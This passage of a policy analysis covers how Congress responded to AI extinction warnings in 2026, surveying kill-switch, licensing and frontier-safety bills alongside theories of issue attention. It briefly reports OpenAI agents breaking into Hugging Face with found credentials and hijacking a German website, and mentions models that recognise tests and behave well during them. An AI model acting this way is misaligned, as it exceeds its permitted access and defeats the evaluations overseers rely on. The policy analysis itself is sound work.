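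The skeptics included at least one senior Democrat, the ranking member who told Solender that Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is often a sensible way to judge lobbyists, but a true warning about an unprecedented disaster would sound extreme too. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee.

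Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, attacked the warnings more directly. On October 5, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, he wrote to Amodei and accused him of an "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about AI's benefits for national security. Investors were discussing valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue.

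Moreno identified a tension in Anthropic's position, but asking Amodei to sound less worried wouldn't make the product safer. Companies selling shares are supposed to tell investors about serious risks. If Amodei believes extinction is possible, keeping quiet before the sale would be worse than mentioning it. Moreno's complaint also fits poorly with the theory that companies warn of disaster to attract investors, since he thought the warnings should deter them.

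Moreno also cited Hubinger's figure of more than 10% alongside Amodei's 25% for AI going "really, really badly", although the two are estimates of different risks. Hawley and Moreno, both Republicans, wrote to AI executives within four weeks of each other. Hawley used Hubinger's warning to justify an investigation, while Moreno used it to argue that Anthropic's leaders were frightening the public.

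### What do Democrats plan for 2027?

House Democrats nominated Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11 in November (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*). He will have much of the control over the House schedule that Johnson used in September. In the Senate, Democrats will choose which committees hold hearings and which bills reach the floor.

Parties usually promote their ranking members when they win a chamber. If Democrats follow that practice, Robert Garcia of California will chair House Oversight, Frank Pallone of New Jersey will chair Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren of California will chair Science. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington will chair Commerce and Warner will chair Intelligence. Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on Senate Homeland Security, is retiring, so Democrats will need someone else to lead that committee. These positions won't be official until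 the new Congress organizes in January.

Democrats' most specific promises concern Nvidia. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department after Huang's reinstatement. Garcia objected to Trump's role in that decision and demanded immediate answers. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee.

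These investigations could leave Congress less time for questions about loss of control. They involve a famous executive, national security and possible favors from the president, so they offer Democrats a political advantage that a technical inquiry into AI safety may not. They could also indirectly help Congress examine loss of control, because staff who learn to investigate one AI company will be better prepared to investigate others.

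House Democrats have already complained about being left out of the Nvidia inquiry. Solender and Curi (2026), in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, reported that Republicans excluded the House Intelligence Committee from Huang's session and that Democrats said they had no part in the decision. From January, Democrats will decide who takes part in such interviews in the House.

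Plans for AI safety are less definite. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said in September that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. No likely chair is widely known to have promised to subpoena the head of an AI laboratory over extinction or loss of control. Some may be waiting to be appointed, or hoping that executives will appear voluntarily once a subpoena is a realistic threat.

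Hearings would be easier for Democrats than legislation. Mesa reports that in September an AI program built by one of Jeffries's staff members recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". The program also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. Jeffries publicly pressed for votes on AI that month, so he at least wasn't following the program's advice.

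Hawley, one of the Republicans most willing to confront AI companies, will lose his subcommittee chairmanship in January. His Democratic successor could continue the investigation, ask for any missing answers to the 16 questions and invite Altman again. If Altman declined a second time, Democrats would have the votes on the full committee to subpoena him.

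## Has public fear changed the laws being proposed?

In mid-2025, the main question about AI in Congress was whether to stop states from regulating it. By December 2026, members were debating how much power the federal government should have to block dangerous AI models. Public fear probably made the later proposals stricter, but incidents involving AI systems better explain why members started writing most of them. None of the proposals is law.

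### How did the agenda change?

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, dominated the debate in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep most nonbudget matters out of such bills. So the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make states accept the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

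Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Many opponents wanted states to stay free to protect children and artists, and neither side said much about extinction.

The White House had similar priorities. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted faster permits, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The Commerce Department had just dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

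States kept legislating, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their newer bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws covering safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful, or "frontier", models. Later attempts at preemption mainly targeted these three laws.

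The federal debate shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the shift "remarkable" and says it was most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

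In less than six months, Trahan, the plan's Democratic sponsor, gave up more and more of that preemption, which had been a central part of the plan. On July 23, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised version that drops preemption. It sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

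### What would the main bills do?

By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The table covers six of the main proposals on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider three of them serious frontier bills: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The description of the superintelligence ban is based on *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

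| Proposal and main backers | Provisions on loss of control | Provisions on other harms | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department would test advanced systems for loss of control; developers could not deploy them without taking part | The same program would examine weapons, critical infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs | Introduced September 2025; not law |
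| AI Kill Switch Act: Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems; Homeland Security could order them to | The orders would also cover systems that are dangerous for other reasons, such as hacking skills | Introduced July 23, 2026; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pauses advanced development | Creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced September 2026; not law |
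| FRONTIER Act: Rep. Trahan (D), originally with Rep. Obernolte (R) | Companies must report loss of control; the revised version adds risks from recursive self-improvement | Audits and emergency orders also cover weapons and cyberattacks | Introduced July 23, 2026; revised in November; not law |
| MONITOR Act: Sen. Schiff (D) | No release without government approval, which could stop a model likely to escape control | Approval would also depend on other serious dangers | New in early December 2026; not law |
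| SAFE AI Act: Reps. Jacobs (D), Beyer (D) and Maloy (R) | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; required human oversight; liability for a model's unintended actions | Government safety standards, testing and incident reports | Discussion draft released December 2, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act shows how lawmakers turn a fear of extinction into legal language. Its July version defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes by a poorly supervised model, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers extinction without naming it, along with far smaller disasters.

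The strictest rules would apply to only a few companies. A "very large" developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Such a company would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal possible after a new finding.

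The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. That works for ordinary accidents but is very hard to apply to extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, so a model that would save more lives than that could pass. With Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, expected deaths exceed 800 million. Because nobody can measure the probability, two evaluators could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions.

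OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so an approval requirement that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. But most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

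A kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time to use it. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity about a week after the company's agents had found and used Hugging Face's credentials. A switch would also do little about a system that had already copied itself to someone else's computers. Still, the requirement is easy to understand and has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of House Energy and Commerce, endorsed the idea in October for models that "go rogue".

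On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Any one senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call reported that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also raised the patchwork of state laws and the race with China, the main arguments of 2025.

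Cruz was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Earlier that month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. By October 9, the Thune and Klobuchar bill still appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

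### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The White House wanted voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord calls for company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and states that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because they are "outstanding people."

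Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord. No new regulator enforces it. The administration can still pressure companies, and its AI task force has set a December 31 deadline for them to hire outside auditors. But a company that misses the deadline won't have broken a law, and a later president could lose interest.

Dario Amodei asks for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

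The waiting period is one of the few proposals aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. It would give people time to test a model before its mistakes or hidden goals could affect its successor. Two or three months may not be enough, though, if the model recognizes the tests and behaves well during them.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had asked for less a month earlier. It was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department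 or outside evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

### What caused the change?

Four explanations are plausible: voters' fear, the incidents, requests from AI companies, and the parties' desire to win elections. They predict different orders of events, so they can be compared with the record.

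#### Voters' fear

Voters' fear did not rise before members wrote the bills, as it should have if it had started the change. About 45% of Americans were concerned in spring 2026 that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as in 2023. Congress spent much of the time in between discussing innovation, China and preemption. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026, both before the warnings and polls of September 2026.

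Public fear is a more plausible explanation for the later changes. Hashim points out that the FRONTIER Act dates from a time when AI safety was a much smaller political issue. After the summer's incidents and the employees' warnings, its preemption clause became harder to defend, and stricter bills followed. Members were also thinking about voters. *The strongest AI bills yet* mentions an op-ed in which Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Trahan made a similar case to Democrats.

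#### The incidents

The incidents explain more of the timing. If they mattered most, bills should appear soon after them and address the problems they exposed. Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials, came about two months before the draft of the Great American AI Act. The kill switch bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its sponsors named the break-in and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models as problems the bill would address, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

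Two days is a short time to write a bill and collect endorsements, so Lieu and Moran had probably begun earlier. The evidence of earlier drafting is stronger for the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill, but the file name of its official summary is dated July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. That summary already listed loss of control as an incident companies must report. The break-in may have helped the bill get attention, but it can't have been the reason for provisions that were already written.

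Incidents don't automatically lead to legislation either. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public and most lawmakers couldn't react until Reuters reported it in September. Even then, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found members occupied with other matters, and the Senate was in recess until September 14. In an Associated Press story that ABC News republished, Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The hijacking led to bills and letters but not a law.

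#### Requests from companies

Company influence is easiest to see in the White House accord, but it also affected at least one bill. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to the July letter from AI company employees. The signers included chief executives, but they signed as individuals and asked for something narrower than most of the bills in the table.

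Similar wording is limited evidence that a company influenced a bill. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic says it has promoted its proposals since June. But Politico traced the language in Anthropic's draft to California's law, so Congress and the company may have copied the same source. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which would make bills similar even if no lobbyist had drafted them.

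The companies did not lead the move toward stricter rules. Anthropic's October draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July, according to Hashim. By then, Jacobs and Beyer were already describing a bill with a federal standards agency and an emergency shutdown power. Amodei's November plan is closer to the SAFE AI Act, but it came after they had described their bill. Company warnings may still have mattered a great deal by making the danger credible, but that would not mean the companies got the particular laws they wanted.

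#### Party advantage

If the parties were mainly looking for an advantage, proposals would multiply before the election, and the minority would write bills that embarrass the majority. Both happened in September and October. Warner forced Cruz to object in public five weeks before the vote. Hashim and Irwin describe Democrats proposing alternatives partly because they feared Republicans would pass their own bill after the election. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and their leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them.

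The election probably also helps explain Trahan's revision. In July, a bill needed Republican leaders' consent to reach the floor, and preemption was the obvious concession to them. By November 19, Democrats had won both chambers, so Trahan needed support from the Democrats who had rejected preemption. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The change in control of Congress explains the revision at least as well as any rise in public fear does.

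But wanting a campaign issue can't explain the bipartisan bills of July, or why Democrats kept writing legislation after the election. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, backed the SAFE AI Act with two Democrats just after a bad election for Republicans. She said she supported it because it would put outside checks on companies and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

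The incidents best explain why loss of control entered so many bills in 2026. Public alarm and the election then made it politically safer to support strict rules and harder to win support for preemption. This conclusion depends on a few bills and their dates, and the causes affect each other. In the same week, voters can become frightened by an incident, employees can issue warnings about it, and the minority party can campaign on it. These causes don't explain Hawley and Blumenthal's bill well, since it came before the major events of 2026. The two senators most likely introduced it because they had been worried since their hearings in 2023.

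### Does opinion move policy?

Political scientists have found that policy often responds to public opinion, but that the response depends on the issue and on who else wants the same thing. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared American opinion on defense and social spending with what the government actually spent. He treated the public's demand for change, *R*, as the gap between the policy people want, *P\**, and the policy they have, *P*:

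*R = P\* − P*

When spending rose, people became less likely to ask for more. This matters for AI because polls usually measure the gap between how much regulation people want and how much they think they have. If a poll finds more people demanding AI rules, they may have become more afraid, or they may have noticed the government removing rules. Trump's deregulation could therefore have increased demand for regulation without making anyone more afraid of extinction. Demand might also fall if Congress passed a weak law that sounded strong.

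Wlezien's model requires people to notice what the government does. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that governments respond more to opinion on issues that matter more to the public. Voters are familiar with federal defense spending, but few could say how the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts differ. Congress therefore has a reason to pass something about AI but much more freedom over what to include.

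Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic about ordinary voters' influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the preferences of middle-income people, people near the top of the income distribution, and organized interest groups.

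With the other groups accounted for, middle-income people's preferences had an effect on policy of only 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Change was also difficult in general. Even when 80% of the public wanted a new policy, it was adopted only about 43% of the time.

*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), a critique by Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the same 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Because the two groups usually agree, it is hard to separate their influence.

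In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI, and several AI chief executives have also asked for oversight. If Congress passes such standards, it may be responding to the public, the executives or both. A ban on superintelligence would be a better test of public influence, because most of the industry opposes it. But a general pause is less popular than outside checks, so if the ban failed, that wouldn't show that Congress had ignored the public.

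### Do leaders move opinion?

Politicians may also influence what voters think. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people don't have fixed answers to survey questions. They hear messages from politicians and the news, accept those that fit their existing loyalties, and answer based on whatever comes to mind. Attentive people tend to move in the same direction when leaders agree, but attentive partisans move apart when leaders split by party.

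YouGov's results look partly like such a split. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Prominent Democrats were demanding action while Trump called the threat a hoax. If Zaller's explanation is right, the public worry that Democratic members cite comes partly from their own side's message.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to test whether voters choose politicians who share their policy views or adopt the views of politicians they already support. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued about investing some Social Security money in the stock market. Voters who learned the candidates' positions mostly adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred. Few switched candidates because of the issue.

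A similar study of AI would need to interview people before and after they learned where their party stood. The published AI polls mostly use new respondents each time, so they can't show whether voters followed party leaders or leaders followed voters. Leaders' influence also can't explain all of the public's concern, because general unease about AI jumped in 2023, before either party had a clear position on extinction, and many Republican voters still see a risk that Trump denies.

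### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics worry that attention to extinction lets companies and lawmakers neglect harms AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and chatbots that endanger children. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide the best direct evidence about the public. Headlines about extinction made participants take the possibility of catastrophe more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

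A finding of no effect is convincing only if the study was large enough to detect one. If the 10,800 participants were split about evenly among three experiments with four groups each, every group had roughly 900 people. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, comparing two such groups would usually detect a drop of about 0.13 points. The experiments could therefore have missed a slight distraction, but probably not one as large as the increase in fear, which was at least a quarter of a point in two of them. They also can't rule out a gradual effect from months of news coverage.

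The result also doesn't automatically apply to Congress. People can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but committee hours and floor time spent on one bill aren't available for another. Congress could therefore neglect present harms even if every member still cared about them.

There is little sign so far that public fear has changed the laws being proposed. In February, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) already listed bills on AI scams and federal officials' use of AI-made content. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced bills on autonomous weapons (UPI, *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*) and children's use of chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act six months later. In October, weeks after the loudest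 extinction warnings, Ruben Gallego published a plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Congress was also failing to pass new laws on present harms long before the recent alarm. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had stalled repeatedly before September 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Since no AI bill was getting floor time, extinction bills could hardly have taken it from the others.

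The Great American AI Act may be an example of crowding out. The 269-page June draft included measures on fraud, whistleblowers and education, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of it into a formal bill that kept the core on frontier models, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The other measures were deferred, but many came from separate bipartisan bills, which could still advance without the larger package.

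Preemption is a more serious threat to laws on present harms, because Congress could give up state protections in exchange for a federal safety law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoided most of this problem by preserving laws that protect minors, general laws such as fraud statutes, and rules on how people use AI. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked a much wider range of state laws, and its supporters said little about extinction.

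## How long does Congress usually attend to a risk?

Congress has no standard attention span for a risk. Political attention tends to come in bursts, and the government often stays more active after a burst than it was before. Attention to AI rose in 2023 and again in 2026, but as of early December 2026 it was too soon to tell whether the second rise was ending.

### Do people get bored with problems?

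In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using pollution as his example. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of his essay. In the first stage, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, who assume that leaders can fix it quickly. In the third, people learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from people who benefit from the status quo. In the fourth, they become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about the problem, and another issue replaces it. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the programs created when interest was highest usually continue.

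September 2026 looks like the second stage, although few people seemed confident of a quick solution. The third would come when voters learned the possible drawbacks of slowing AI, such as delayed medical advances or a smaller lead over China, and their interest would then fall even if the danger had not.

Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are not exciting in themselves. Extinction would hurt everyone, so it doesn't fit the first condition, but nobody is suffering from it yet, which makes it easy to forget. Downs also thought conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterward, but the reverse may be true of AI. If systems keep getting more capable, new incidents could interrupt the decline in interest.

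Downs relied on his own observations rather than counts, and he did not say how long each stage lasts, so his theory is hard to disprove. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) point out in *AIDS in the 1980s* that such theories do not easily explain issues that stay in the news for years. Congress clearly hasn't dropped Downs's own example, the environment. EESI, an environmental policy institute, counted 180 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in *On the Hill in 2025*, though many of them may have been about energy supply.

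### Do new agencies outlive the alarm?

If Congress acts on a risk before the public discovers the costs of addressing it, the alarm will already have produced agencies with staff and clients to defend them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) made this point and then tested Downs's ideas on 2,071 changes to federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982.

Peters and Hogwood compared agency activity in 12 policy areas with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Agency activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and a decade later in four. This fits the idea that government responds to the public, though decades are too long to show which came first in the seven areas where both peaked together.

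Peters and Hogwood's tables include 786 creations of organizations, 973 replacements and only 312 abolitions without a replacement. The tables don't track individual agencies, so they don't give an average lifespan. They suggest that an AI agency created during an alarm would probably survive in some form, perhaps with a different name and purpose, as the AI Safety Institute did in 2025.

Peters and Hogwood also report that activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. In defense, international affairs and welfare, activity per year was higher after the peak than before it. It was lower in transportation, which they count as a rise, and in housing, which they leave out of the comparison.

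### How quickly does activity fall?

One simple way to measure how long Congress attends to a risk is to count the hearings on it each year and see how many years the count takes to fall from its peak to half that level. The usual data source for Congress is the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts hearings by topic. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Datasets* page lists 103,077 hearings in its collection, from 1946 to 2021.

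Peters and Hogwood's figures allow a rougher version of this calculation, with agency changes instead of hearings and decades instead of years. The government made 250 changes to defense organizations in the peak decade, the 1940s, or 25 a year. In the 1950s it made 81, or 8.1 a year, which is well below half the peak, even though the Cold War was under way. The table gives the same calculation for the other areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

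| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year at peak | Changes per year in next decade | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 25.0 | 8.1 | 32% |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 3.2 | 1.3 | 41% |
| Transportation | 1960s | 3.7 | 1.8 | 48% |
| Welfare | 1960s | 3.5 | 2.0 | 57% |
| International affairs | 1940s | 2.7 | 1.6 | 59% |

Three of the five fell below half of their peak by the next decade. But in the 1960s housing climbed back to 63% of its peak, so a fall below half doesn't mean that interest is over. Defense activity fell mainly because World War II had ended and the government no longer needed some of its wartime agencies, not because Congress got bored.

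Counts of hearings have their own problems. The Policy Agendas Project includes hearings by subcommittees, task forces and joint committees, according to its *Congressional Hearings* (2025) description. But a simple count gives a brief, poorly attended session the same weight as a famous one. Data for the latest year are always incomplete, which can look like a fall in interest. Counts can also easily miss private briefings and informal roundtables.

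The answer can change depending on which hearings are counted. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* records that the House Agriculture Committee held 30 full-committee hearings in 2005–2006 and 15 in 2007–2008. By the half-peak measure, the committee's attention had dropped off within two years. But the count leaves out subcommittee hearings, and some committees do most of their work in subcommittees. Control of the House had also just changed parties.

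### Windows and sudden change

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarize his theory as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, including the public mood and which party is in power. When the streams come together, they open a "policy window" in which advocates can get their proposals onto the agenda.

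In September 2026 the problem was obvious and several draft bills existed, but Republican leaders didn't want to act. Kingdon's theory suggests that the change of control in January 2027 could matter more than a small drop in public concern. The window for passing a bill would still be narrow, because President Trump can veto it and such windows usually last only as long as the press and public are paying attention.

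DeLeo and colleagues review research that has found that a single event seldom opens a policy window. Windows open more often after officials have seen the same kind of failure several times. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because the clearest sign that a window was open is that legislation passed.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a different pattern, long periods of stability interrupted by short periods of rapid change, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Most of the time, a few committees, agencies and companies handle a subject and agree on what it is about, while everyone else ignores it. If the subject's public image changes, other committees and groups join in and attract still more attention. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, uses nuclear power as an example. Americans expected it to be "too cheap to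 meter" in 1955 but thought it was dangerous two decades later.

For AI, this theory predicts years of little change followed by a burst of major change. It also implies that the length of the burst matters less than what Congress creates during it, because new agencies and rules can shape the next quiet period. A few months of attention could have effects for decades if Congress passed a law, but almost none otherwise.

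Baumgartner and Jones based the theory on nine issues, including pesticides and smoking, according to *Studying Policy Dynamics*, which they wrote with a colleague. Peters and Hogwood's older data offer a partial check. In every policy area, the busiest of the five decades had at least 29% of the agency changes, compared with about 20% if they had been spread evenly. For the environment, the figure was 67%. This fits a pattern of bursts but doesn't help predict when the next one will come.

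### Which events get attention?

*After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, examines how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect the policy agenda. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that worse could follow, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

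The Hugging Face break-in meets most of this definition. It was sudden, had an identifiable victim and suggested worse to come. But most participants in the focus groups that August had not heard of it. The hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents fits less well, because the public learned of it months later. Companies are often the first to know about an AI incident, and if they delay telling the public, the event can have much less effect.

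Birkland found that disasters got more attention when they did more damage and received more news coverage, but that the politics of each field also made a large difference (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*). His model explained earthquakes better than hurricanes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. An AI incident that hurts nobody should therefore get only modest attention unless people are already organized to use it.

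Extinction risk may also resemble a pandemic more than an earthquake, since experts see it coming and the evidence builds gradually. DeLeo and colleagues compared disease outbreaks with *New York Times* coverage and mentions in the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. They found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, although it was neither sudden nor limited to one place, but that it had not yet led to much learning that would help with similar dangers. They also argue that warning signs can have as much effect as a sudden disaster if enough of them arrive quickly. Three AI companies disclosed security incidents within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, which comes close to such a rapid series of warnings.

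Attention doesn't reliably lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own explanation. When Congress does pass a law, it may just give more money to existing programs.

### Why do worries about technology come back?

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers an explanation specific to new technologies. As a technology becomes popular, people begin to blame it for wider changes in society. Politicians gain publicity by standing up to the companies, then ask scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they repeat the basic questions asked about the previous technology. Before they finish, people start worrying about a newer technology instead.

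On this account, concern about AI would last until something else replaced it. But each new AI model might renew the worry. Frequent new models could also keep safety research permanently behind, because a finding about last year's system may not apply to this year's.

Orben's examples are mostly about children and media, from radio dramas to smartphones, and the article does not count how often the cycle occurs. Many old fears now seem silly, but that is little evidence of whether an AI system could escape human control. Orben also discusses a reason not to wait for certainty, which is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, people may depend on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive.

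### Has attention to AI started to fall?

No single dataset tracks Congress's attention to AI from 2023 to December 2026, and the Policy Agendas Project's hearings data ends too early to do so. The partial evidence suggests that after 2023, Congress stayed interested in AI but became less interested in its most extreme risks.

The subjects of congressional hearings on AI have changed over time. The first three of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings were about rules, principles and legislation for AI, and the fourth was about the future of journalism, according to the titles listed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* mentions a House hearing planned for January 2024 on using AI in Congress's work. By April 2025, another hearing was about the economics of AI, data centers and electricity, according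 to The National Law Review.

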